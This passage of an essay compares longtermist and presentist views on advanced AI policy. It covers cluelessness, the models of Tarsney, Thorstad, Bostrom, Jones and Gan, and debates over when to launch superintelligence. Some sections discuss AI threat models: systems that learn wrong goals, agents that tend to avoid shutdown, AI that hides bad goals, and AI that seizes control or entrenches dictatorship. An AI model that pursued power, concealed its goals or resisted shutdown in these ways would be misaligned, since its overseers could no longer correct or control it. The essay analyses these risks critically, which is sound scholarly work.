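The rate also falls if the danger passes. If the chance of extinction is 0.2% a year forever, humanity can expect to last another 500 years, which at 100 million births a year means 50 billion more people. If the chance is instead 0.2% a year for one century and 0.001% a year after that, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the century and can then expect to last another 100,000 years, so the expected number of future people is about eight trillion. Two futurists who both set pure time preference at zero can therefore differ by a factor of more than 100 on how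 much is at stake, because they disagree about how dangerous the world will be after 2126.

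## Can choices about AI predictably change the distant future?

Suppose two ministers have to decide whether to hold back a powerful AI system for a year. Both give later people the same weight as people alive today. One supports the delay because it might protect everyone who lives later. The other opposes it because she can foresee that some patients will die during the year, but doubts that anyone can foresee how the delay will affect the world of 2200. Since the ministers already agree on how much later people count, arguments about moral weight won't settle their dispute.

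### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman turned a doubt like hers into an objection to consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make actions right or wrong. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his reasoning. Many actions affect who comes into existence, which has further effects that nobody can trace. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total, so we have almost no idea which actions are best.

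In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The few seconds this takes change which children other people conceive, and what those children do matters far more than the help did. Greaves argues that these effects don't die away over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. Nor do the good and bad effects cancel out, because the sum of random gains and losses tends to drift away from zero. If you win or lose £1 on each toss of a coin, you will on average be about £8 up or down after 100 tosses, and about £80 after 10,000.

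So nobody can know that helping the old lady will turn out for the best. Greaves thinks we can still decide whether to help, because the decision depends on expected value. Stopping to help might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to do so. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so we can decide based on the benefit to the old lady.

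Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, the idea that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when our evidence favours none of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much less if you divide them into red, blue, green and so on. Greaves thinks this is a much smaller problem than Lenman supposes. She seems right about the tyrant, since the two possibilities are mirror images and there is no other obvious way to divide them up.

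The year's delay is harder to assess because it would give safety researchers more time, but a less careful competitor might use the year to catch up. These systematic reasons point in opposite directions, and we can't assume they balance. Greaves calls such cases complex cluelessness and accepts that the principle of indifference doesn't help with them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

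But complex cluelessness is also a problem for the second minister. If the patients survive, they will have children, vote and spend money, with effects that last for generations. Someone who gives later people no weight can ignore these effects, but the minister counts later people equally, so she can't favour the patients just because their deaths are the part she can foresee. Cluelessness also doesn't show that later people matter less. The forum post *consequentialism and cluelessness* points out that what matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it.

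### How long does an effect last?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney quantifies the doubt that choices can predictably change the distant future. He accepts that forecasts get worse the further ahead they go, and he knows of no body of forecasts that extends beyond a century. So he considers changes that tend to last once made. The situation without the change would also have to last, because a reform that parliament would have passed ten years later anyway makes only ten years' difference.

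Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. He deliberately assumes this is very hard. If everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, a total of ten quadrillion working hours, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. The $1 million buys 20,000 of those hours, so it raises the chance by two in 100 trillion.

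Even if the money makes the difference, a later event may wipe out its effect. Humanity might survive the thousand years and then destroy itself, or another intelligent species might have evolved to replace it. Suppose such events occur at a constant rate of k per year. The chance that the effect still matters t years into the period after the first thousand years is then:

e^(−kt)

If k is one in 10,000, the chance is 90% after 1,000 years, 37% after 10,000, and less than 0.01% after 100,000. This works like a discount rate, but it applies to the effect of the choice and implies nothing about how much future people matter.

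If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys six billion years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit is roughly the change in probability times the annual value times the average duration, which is 1/k. If k is one in 10,000, the benefit is 1.2 years of healthy life, compared with 10,000 from public health. Safety does better only if k is below about one in 83 million. If humanity settles other stars, much more is at stake later, and k only has to be below about one in 7,400.

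Less pessimistic assumptions move the threshold by a factor of 500,000. If the $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supports 100 times as much value as Earth does today, safety does better whenever k is below one in 167, even if people never settle other stars. The model clarifies what the ministers disagree about, but it can't show which of them is right unless someone can estimate those numbers more precisely.

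Tarsney also thinks the effects of reforming institutions and values probably fade faster than the effects of reducing extinction risk, because people can more easily reverse such reforms or achieve them later. If so, the long-term effects of Forethought's proposals for spreading power over AGI are more doubtful than those of efforts to prevent extinction, unless AI makes institutions much more durable.

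### Why permanent danger makes safety less valuable

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that a dangerous world may not be the best place to spend money on survival if the danger never ends. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and each carries the same extinction risk, r. Someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risks.

1. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + …, which adds up to v/r.
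2. Cutting this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r raises the chance of surviving it by fr.
3. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk gives us more danger to remove but shortens the future we would be saving in exact proportion. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v, or a tenth of the value of a century. With r at 2%, the chance rises from 98% to 98.2% and survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

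Other assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. With r at 20%, cutting the risk in every future century by 10% gains only five-ninths of v. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, so that the tenth is worth 100 times the present one, cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 4.5v.

The gain is much larger if the danger ends. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. Survival is then worth 10,000v instead of 5v, so the same rise from 80% to 82% gains 200v. The table extends the comparison to longer periods of danger, assuming a 20% risk per century while the danger lasts and a 10% cut in this century's risk. The one-century column applies Thorstad's formula, and the other figures are his.

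| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 3v | 0.1v |

In Thorstad's analogy, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend should spend heavily on staying alive. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

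Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety depends on the same assumption. Their low estimate of 100 trillion future people corresponds to ten billion lives a century and a constant risk of 0.01% per century. If the risk stayed at 20%, humanity could expect only 50 billion lives after avoiding the catastrophe. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save 0.05 lives instead of the 100 they estimate, only twice as many as spending it on bednets.

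The forum post *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* reports Thorstad's view that leading models inflate the value of reducing extinction risk by many orders of magnitude, partly because of how they treat cumulative risk. In an illustrative case where the risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth barely changes that. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* has since extended the basic model to allow for more realistic patterns of risk and effects that last for different lengths of time.

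But the second minister needs to be very confident that the danger won't end. Suppose she gives a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected gain is then 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v, which is 21 times the gain if she ruled out the fall.

### Will the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in a "time of perils" because its technology had advanced faster than its wisdom. Thorstad examines three reasons to think this period will be short and finds all of them too weak to support the large fall in risk that this would require.

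The first is that humanity will grow wiser. For example, greater unity would make governments care about everyone's survival, not just their own citizens'. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people such a government cares about by at most 20, while a fall from 20% to 0.01% is a factor of 2,000.

The second argument comes from economics. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's model shows that this could eventually drive the risk of extinction towards zero. Thorstad replies that consumption creates the danger in this model, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine built to deflect asteroids away from Earth could be used to send one towards it.

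Settling other planets would help protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars too.

These replies seem mostly right, but they address each reason separately, and several modest improvements could multiply together. Thorstad also sets aside a fourth reason, the most important one for the ministers, which is that AI itself could end the danger by giving control of civilization to a single entity that could manage every other threat.

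### Could AI lock in the future?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because their founders die and their successors read the rules differently. AI systems could keep exact copies of the founders' instructions, check the copies against one another for errors, and replace any AI official whose aims had changed. Hardly anything could remove such an institution if it had no serious rivals.

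This would answer both Tarsney and Thorstad. In Tarsney's model, k would fall close to zero, even for changes in values and institutions. In Thorstad's, the risk after this century could be tiny. The next few decades would also be unusually important, because whoever designed the first such institution might determine how people live for longer than our species has existed.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen. Even if a technology makes permanence possible, someone would still have to want it and then defeat or join with every rival. New dangers may also appear. Tarsney notes that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that now worry us, so it would be rash to assume that the AI of 2100 will have dealt with all those still to come.

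A permanent institution might also be terrible. An AI-backed dictatorship could make extinction very unlikely while giving its subjects lives barely worth living, or worse. In Thorstad's formula, the later centuries would then be worth much less than v, and reaching them might not be a gain. This gives a futurist a strong reason to care about which institution wins, but it weakens the claim that survival matters most.

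The most serious doubt is whether we can foresee the effects of our choices. Tarsney suggests that some features of our institutions or values may lock in, but that we may understand societies too poorly to know which ones. A rule that a government writes for AI in 2026 could last a million years, or a later government could scrap it in 2030. Some choices seem easier to judge than others. Preventing one person from controlling an army of AI soldiers would make permanent dictatorship less likely in most of the ways it might come about. It is much harder to say which voting rules an international AI agency should adopt to benefit people living in the year 50,000.

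### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Even a futurist who accepts lock-in needs some reason to think AI is dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises a leading argument for this, which starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them rob banks. Similarly, Thorstad points out, the usefulness of power doesn't mean that AI systems will pursue it, let alone pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity.

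Defenders of the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require. He asked GPT-4o, which he says was far from the best model available, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

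Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows, roughly, that under most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. He objects that training doesn't pick an agent's values at random. Similarly, a decent person's desire to help a stranger isn't a matter of luck, even though there are many more ways to harm the stranger than to help her.

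Many longtermists consider AI the largest existential risk of this century, so Thorstad concludes that doubts about this argument make longtermism less compelling. These doubts also make work on poverty, climate change or the immediate harms of AI relatively more attractive.

Thorstad's criticism shows that the argument has gaps, but not that the risk is low. What a chatbot says in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do over a long task with real tools, and Thorstad acknowledges that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. The lock-in argument also doesn't depend on machines seeking power for themselves, since people could use perfectly obedient AI to set up a permanent dictatorship.

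Expert estimates of the danger vary widely. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

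These figures deserve only limited weight. When the AI Impacts survey asked about the chance of the same outcome through a failure to control advanced AI, the median answer was higher, at 10%, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Both sets of estimates are old by the standards of the field, and they predate the AI agents that worried Amodei in September 2026.

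Knowing how AI works may not help much with this kind of forecast. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that debates over whether AGI will transform society depend largely on people's views about history and technological change, and less on technical facts. They report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

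### Tiny chances of enormous value

Some people reject the futurist's argument because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large number. If a stranger promised to save a trillion trillion lives in return for your wallet, you might think there was a one-in-a-trillion chance he was telling the truth. Handing over the wallet would then save a trillion lives in expectation, but most people would keep it. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such offers fanaticism.

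Tarsney takes this worry seriously because it applies to his own results. Suppose humanity has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars and, if it does, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a state where events that wipe out our influence happen less than once in a million years. On those assumptions, the $1 million for safety is worth about 47 times as much as the same money for public health. But most of the expected value could then depend on events whose joint probability is one in a billion billion or less. On more favourable assumptions, the probability is one in a hundred million or more. Tarsney has also examined when we may ignore small chances, and he finds cases like this borderline.

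Futurists reply that informed estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are not tiny. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction is about one in 260, which would be an alarming risk on a flight. If extinction would kill the eight billion people now alive, that chance amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI risk to the stranger's promise, but it doesn't answer the whole objection, because the risk of a catastrophe may be 5% while the chance that one donor prevents it is one in a billion. A chance that small doesn't by itself make the donation foolish. It makes sense to wear a seat belt even though the chance that it saves your life on any one journey is far below one in a million. A government also has much more influence than a donor. In the earlier examples, a year's delay cut the risk by between one in ten thousand and one in a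 thousand.

The claim of enormous value is harder to defend, because it also requires the danger to pass and humanity to last for many thousands of centuries. A futurist who thinks there is a 10% chance of this isn't being fanatical, but one who relies on a one in a trillion chance is in much the same position as the person in Pascal's mugging, who gives up a wallet for a tiny chance of a vast reward.

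### What would change the ministers' minds?

The second minister should become more willing to support the delay if people prove better at long-range prediction than she expects. Researchers could test this by recording forecasts now about the effects of particular AI policies in 10 and 20 years, then measuring how quickly accuracy falls. She should also reconsider if safety methods keep working on one generation of AI after another without new kinds of failure, because that would suggest the danger can end. Evidence for lock-in would include AI systems that keep the same goals through retraining and deliberate tampering, especially if governments began putting such systems in charge of courts or armies.

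The first minister should become more doubtful if every danger people control is replaced by a new one of similar size. The same is true if AI treaties collapse within a few years, or if each new model's values depend on its latest training and hardly at all on the rules its developers first wrote.

Both ministers should lower their estimate of the risk if tests show that much more capable AI agents regularly pass up chances to gain power at people's expense, even when they have no reason to think anyone is watching, and raise it if the agents take those chances. Either result would be better evidence about the danger this century than about whether that danger will pass.

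The ministers could not directly confirm a risk of 0.01% a century from past events, because civilization is less than a hundred centuries old. They would have to rely on evidence about causes, such as whether anyone could still build a dangerous AI system once others had learned to build safe ones.

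## What each view implies for how fast to build advanced AI

In the earlier examples, a million patients died because of a year's delay. Bostrom considers a technology that might prevent nearly all deaths, which now number about 62 million a year. Waiting for such a technology is extremely harmful to people alive now, but much less harmful to humanity as a whole, because other people are born in the meantime.

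### A risky operation for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch a superintelligent AI if only existing people's interests count, a view that "Astronomical Waste" discussed only briefly. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. She may die in surgery, but without it she can expect only a few more months, and if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and hope to live that long. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use, because anyone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

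He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Where x is the probability of universal death, launching raises life expectancy if:

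(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If people now have about 40 years left to live and would have 1,400 if advanced AI succeeded, building it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years, that chance would have to be below about 33%. If each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to about 67%.

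On this reasoning, a 4% chance of living 1,400 years is better than a certainty of living 40. Most people would refuse that gamble, and Bostrom grants that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this with a mild adjustment from health economics, which makes each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before. In the choice above, the adjustment makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97% to 93%.

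### How long to wait for safer AI

A launch can also come later, after researchers have made the system safer. Suppose the risk of universal death would be p₀ today and falls at a rate of r a year. Yearly mortality is m₀ before the launch (2.5%, to match a life expectancy of 40 years) and m₁ after a successful one (0.07%). Bostrom finds that existing people can expect to live longest if the launch comes after this many years:

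t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or negative, launching at once is best. The table applies his approach to an illustrative case in which the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year.

| What people value | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 9.5 years | 19% |
| Later years less, at a 3% discount rate | 11.6 years | 16% |
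| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 26% |
| The same, with life incomparably better after launch | 3.4 years | 35% |

In the second row, discounting favours a later launch because it shrinks the value of distant centuries but hardly changes how bad it is to die soon. When life after the launch would be much better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. Waiting a few years still makes sense in this example, however good that life would be, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

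An early launch makes sense when safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly. If the risk starts at 50% and every year of life counts equally, waiting is pointless when research lowers the risk by only 1% a year. If research removes 80% of the remaining risk each year, about two years is enough. At steady rates between these extremes, waiting more than about ten years is never worthwhile. Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls at a fairly slow but useful rate.

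Safety progress may not be steady, though. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and much slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, it is often best to wait until AGI is possible, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. It may even be worth hurrying to reach that stage. In one of his scenarios, AGI would normally arrive after five years, but existing people do best if developers speed up and launch after 1.3 years.

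Researchers would also learn more about the danger during the pause. Bostrom suggests launching soon if the system keeps passing safety tests and waiting if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. The tests he models can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

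Better medicine would reduce the number of existing people who die while waiting for AGI. Suppose people became confident that, within five years, ordinary medical research would slow age-related decline by 90%. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year wait would then lead to no more deaths among existing people than a wait of less than ten years would now. A presentist who wants to live for centuries therefore has a reason to support research on ageing, whether or not it involves AGI.

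### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date also varies between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch, and someone whose life is going badly has less to lose from an early one. Many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues that anyone who accepts this extra weight should usually want to launch sooner than the calculations above imply.

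One could reply that the launch should come much later, because a 70-year-old has already had a full life, while a child could lose nearly a whole life. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show whether a child who has had only ten years has a stronger claim to more.

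### Bostrom's advice and its limits

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully.

He gives several reasons why a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work could move to less careful countries or to the military. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months.

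Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories share the decision.

### One model, two launch dates

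A simplified model, with illustrative numbers, shows how much the launch date depends on who counts. Suppose that a launch either kills everyone or leads to a future so good that nothing before it matters much in comparison. The risk again starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year. While the world waits, those who count face a yearly danger, m, of being lost before the launch. The chance that they reach the good future after a wait of t years is:

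e^(−mt) × (1 − 0.5e^(−0.1t))

The best launch date follows in three steps:

1. When the risk has fallen to p, waiting longer lowers it at a rate of 0.1 × p a year.
2. Waiting also loses a fraction m of those who count each year. This matters only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the cost is m × (1 − p).
3. It is best to launch when the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when p = m/(m + 0.1).

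Bostrom credits a timing condition of this kind to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021. In Binder's version, the right time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has slowed to the rate of background danger.

For someone who counts only existing people, m is those people's mortality, 2.5% a year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.025/0.125, or 20%, which takes about nine years. For someone who counts all future people equally, individual deaths hardly affect the total, because other people will be born, so m is instead the annual chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, which takes about 39 years.

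| Launch date | Chance that someone alive now reaches the good future | Chance that humanity reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 37% | 95% |

Waiting until year 39 instead of year 9 raises humanity's chances by 16 percentage points but lowers the chances of a person alive now by 27. More than 60% of existing people would die before the later launch. Yet presentists and futurists would both favour waiting at first and reject an immediate launch at a 50% risk.

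At a risk of 20%, another year of safety research is worthwhile for existing people if it lowers the risk by more than about two percentage points. For all future people, the threshold is about 0.08 points. So presentists and futurists disagree only about years in which research would lower the risk by an amount between those two.

The gap between the launch dates depends heavily on how fast research makes AI safer. If safety improves by 2% a year, a presentist would launch immediately and a futurist would wait about 118 years. At 50% a year, the presentist would wait about five years and the futurist about 11. A higher risk of extinction from other causes also brings the dates closer. If that risk were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the futurist would launch after 17 years rather than 39.

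As in the comparison with bednets, giving later people less weight changes little. If a good launch secures 100 trillion later lives, counting each as a thousandth of a present life moves the model's best launch date only from about 39 years away to about 33.

### What young people stand to lose

The presentist launch date is probably too early even for existing people, because it assumes that a constant 2.5% of them die each year. The current rate is about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year. With that rate, the best time to launch in the simplified model is after about 19 years, when the risk is 7%. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, so a more realistic answer is between nine and 19 years.

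Young and old people also have conflicting interests, which an average doesn't show. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year. In the model, the risk from launching is still nearly 7% after 20 years, and another year of research would lower it by about 0.6 points. For most healthy 40-year-olds, an immediate end to disease and ageing would reduce the risk of dying that year by less than that. A young person who cares only about herself could therefore want to wait for decades, much as a futurist does, while an 85-year-old has good reason to want the launch now.

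Bostrom accepts that young people can wait longer. He also says that an old person might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but that grandchildren love their grandparents too and so might prefer an earlier one. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. That may be true on average, but anyone whose relatives are all young still faces the conflict. A global death rate doesn't determine how a government should weigh one generation's survival against another's.

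### Objections to counting only life-years

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that most people would never trade a large chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, and a calculation that covers only existing people's own welfare leaves that concern out.

Several people in the online discussion similarly argued that existing people want more than long and healthy lives. They may also want humanity to continue, or to live in a world they can understand. One participant wrote that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive dies happy.

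Bostrom replied that the wish for the world not to end needs an analysis that isn't limited to existing people. He also argued that, in practice, governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on benefits for the present population, and often leave debts to their successors. His critics answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and expect nuclear waste sites to last for hundreds of years.

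Bostrom may be right about how governments spend money, but the critics have the better argument about the calculation. If a woman alive today strongly wants humanity to survive her, extinction would frustrate that wish, and a presentist who respects people's wishes has to count it. How much the wish should change the launch date depends on how many people share it and how much of their own lives they would give up for it.

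Another critic compared the paper's stance to that of someone willing to kill anyone who gets in their way. An example helps show which parts of this charge are fair. Suppose a treatment would certainly kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Someone who only adds up years of life would have to approve of it, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, even though more than seven billion people would die to extend the lives of the rest.

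But a person-affecting view doesn't require this, because the treatment is a disaster for most of the people it affects. Another participant pointed out that many people hold such views out of altruism, not selfishness. Bostrom defended his method by saying that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without endorsing it. He asked whether his critics would also condemn his earlier papers on the impersonal view, since governments follow that view even less.

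Häggström expects readers to ignore such qualifications. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that this follows if only existing people count. The accusation is hard to prove, since Bostrom states the restriction near the start. But a policymaker could easily remember the comparison with surgery and forget the restriction.

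Häggström's strongest objection is that nobody has asked the world's population for consent to superintelligence, as surgeons ask patients before they operate. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's people, though not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. This objection doesn't depend on how much future people count, because people may have a right to refuse the gamble even if an early launch would raise everyone's life expectancy.

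### When the worst outcome is not death

Bostrom's main calculations treat extinction as the bad outcome. One participant in the discussion thought it more likely that a small group would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another disagreed, arguing that machines would leave the powerful with no economic use for servants. The first replied that people have often dominated others just for the sake of it.

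If such servitude is possible, longer lives could mean longer suffering. Suppose there is a 3% chance that people live for 1,400 years in misery, and that each of those years is as bad as an ordinary year is good. The expected loss is equivalent to 42 ordinary years, more than the average person has left. Someone who cares only about existing people could therefore reject an AI system even if it was very unlikely to kill anyone.

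### Paying for safety without counting future people

Presentists can also have strong reasons to spend money on AI safety. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. They think many precautions are worth the money even if only citizens now alive count, and that voters would not accept the sacrifices required if future people counted fully.

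The argument relies on the value that governments already place on preventing deaths. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety measures. At that price, lowering every American's chance of dying by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 a person, or $340 billion for a population of 340 million.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same idea to AI. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to deal with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country's yearly income per person.

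How much of this is worth spending depends on what the money achieves. In a rough calculation, Jones multiplies three cautious estimates:

- Raising spending by 1% reduces the risk by 0.01%.
- The risk is 1%.
- The rest of an average life is worth 180 years of consumption.

The product is 1.8%, so a country should spend that share of its GDP on reducing the risk. His full model gives larger figures. In one case, the risk over the next decade is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 0.5% instead, the best level is 8.3%.

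Nobody knows how well spending to reduce AI risk works, so Jones tries many combinations of assumptions. On average, the justified spending is over 8% of GDP, and in most cases it is at least 1%. Spending is not worthwhile in some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones gives future generations no weight in any of these calculations. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed, so the results support safety work more directly than delay.

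### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones had earlier asked how much danger a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People can stop using it once they are rich enough. Jones starts from an estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth six times what an average person consumes in a year. It is worth continuing as long as:

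risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year

At the start, 1% × 6 is less than 10%, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they should stop when it is worth ten times their yearly consumption. When that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

| How fast extra money loses value | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
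|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, 2% × 6 is 12%, which exceeds 10%, so people should not use the AI at all in any of these cases.

This model counts later people's welfare at a discount and assumes a constant population that lasts forever. The population size and the discount rate cancel out because they multiply the benefits of growth and the losses from extinction equally. In this simple case, the acceptable risk therefore doesn't depend on how heavily we discount the future.

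Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly cautious result with a model of AI that takes over the economy. They weigh faster growth against the loss of future welfare if humans go extinct. Under the assumptions about risk aversion they think most realistic, society should pay a lot to reduce the risk, and may do better without such AI if it can't eliminate the risk. The gamble becomes attractive only if extra wealth can keep adding to welfare without limit. They also warn that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company executives who are much more willing to take such risks than most people.

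Bostrom's limits are far higher mainly because AI might lengthen lives, rather than because it might make people richer. Extra money soon adds little to a person's life, but another healthy decade may be worth nearly as much as the last. Jones agrees that large risks can become acceptable if AI greatly reduces mortality. So how fast presentists should want to build AI depends on whether it would cure ageing or mostly make people richer. If it only made people richer, many presentists should accept no more risk than a cautious futurist would.

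### What a pause buys

Both launch dates in the simplified model depend on how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a government can promise without knowing that rate. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger systems and doing safety research. The government wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling. It also wants no stage of development to arrive more than a year late, in case a rival overtakes.

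Gan's example uses judgments from a research group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A year's delay extends this to 30 months. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the rate Gan fits to the group's judgments, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so all of them together take 17.2 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as this rate assumes, 30 months is not enough, and no policy can keep both promises.

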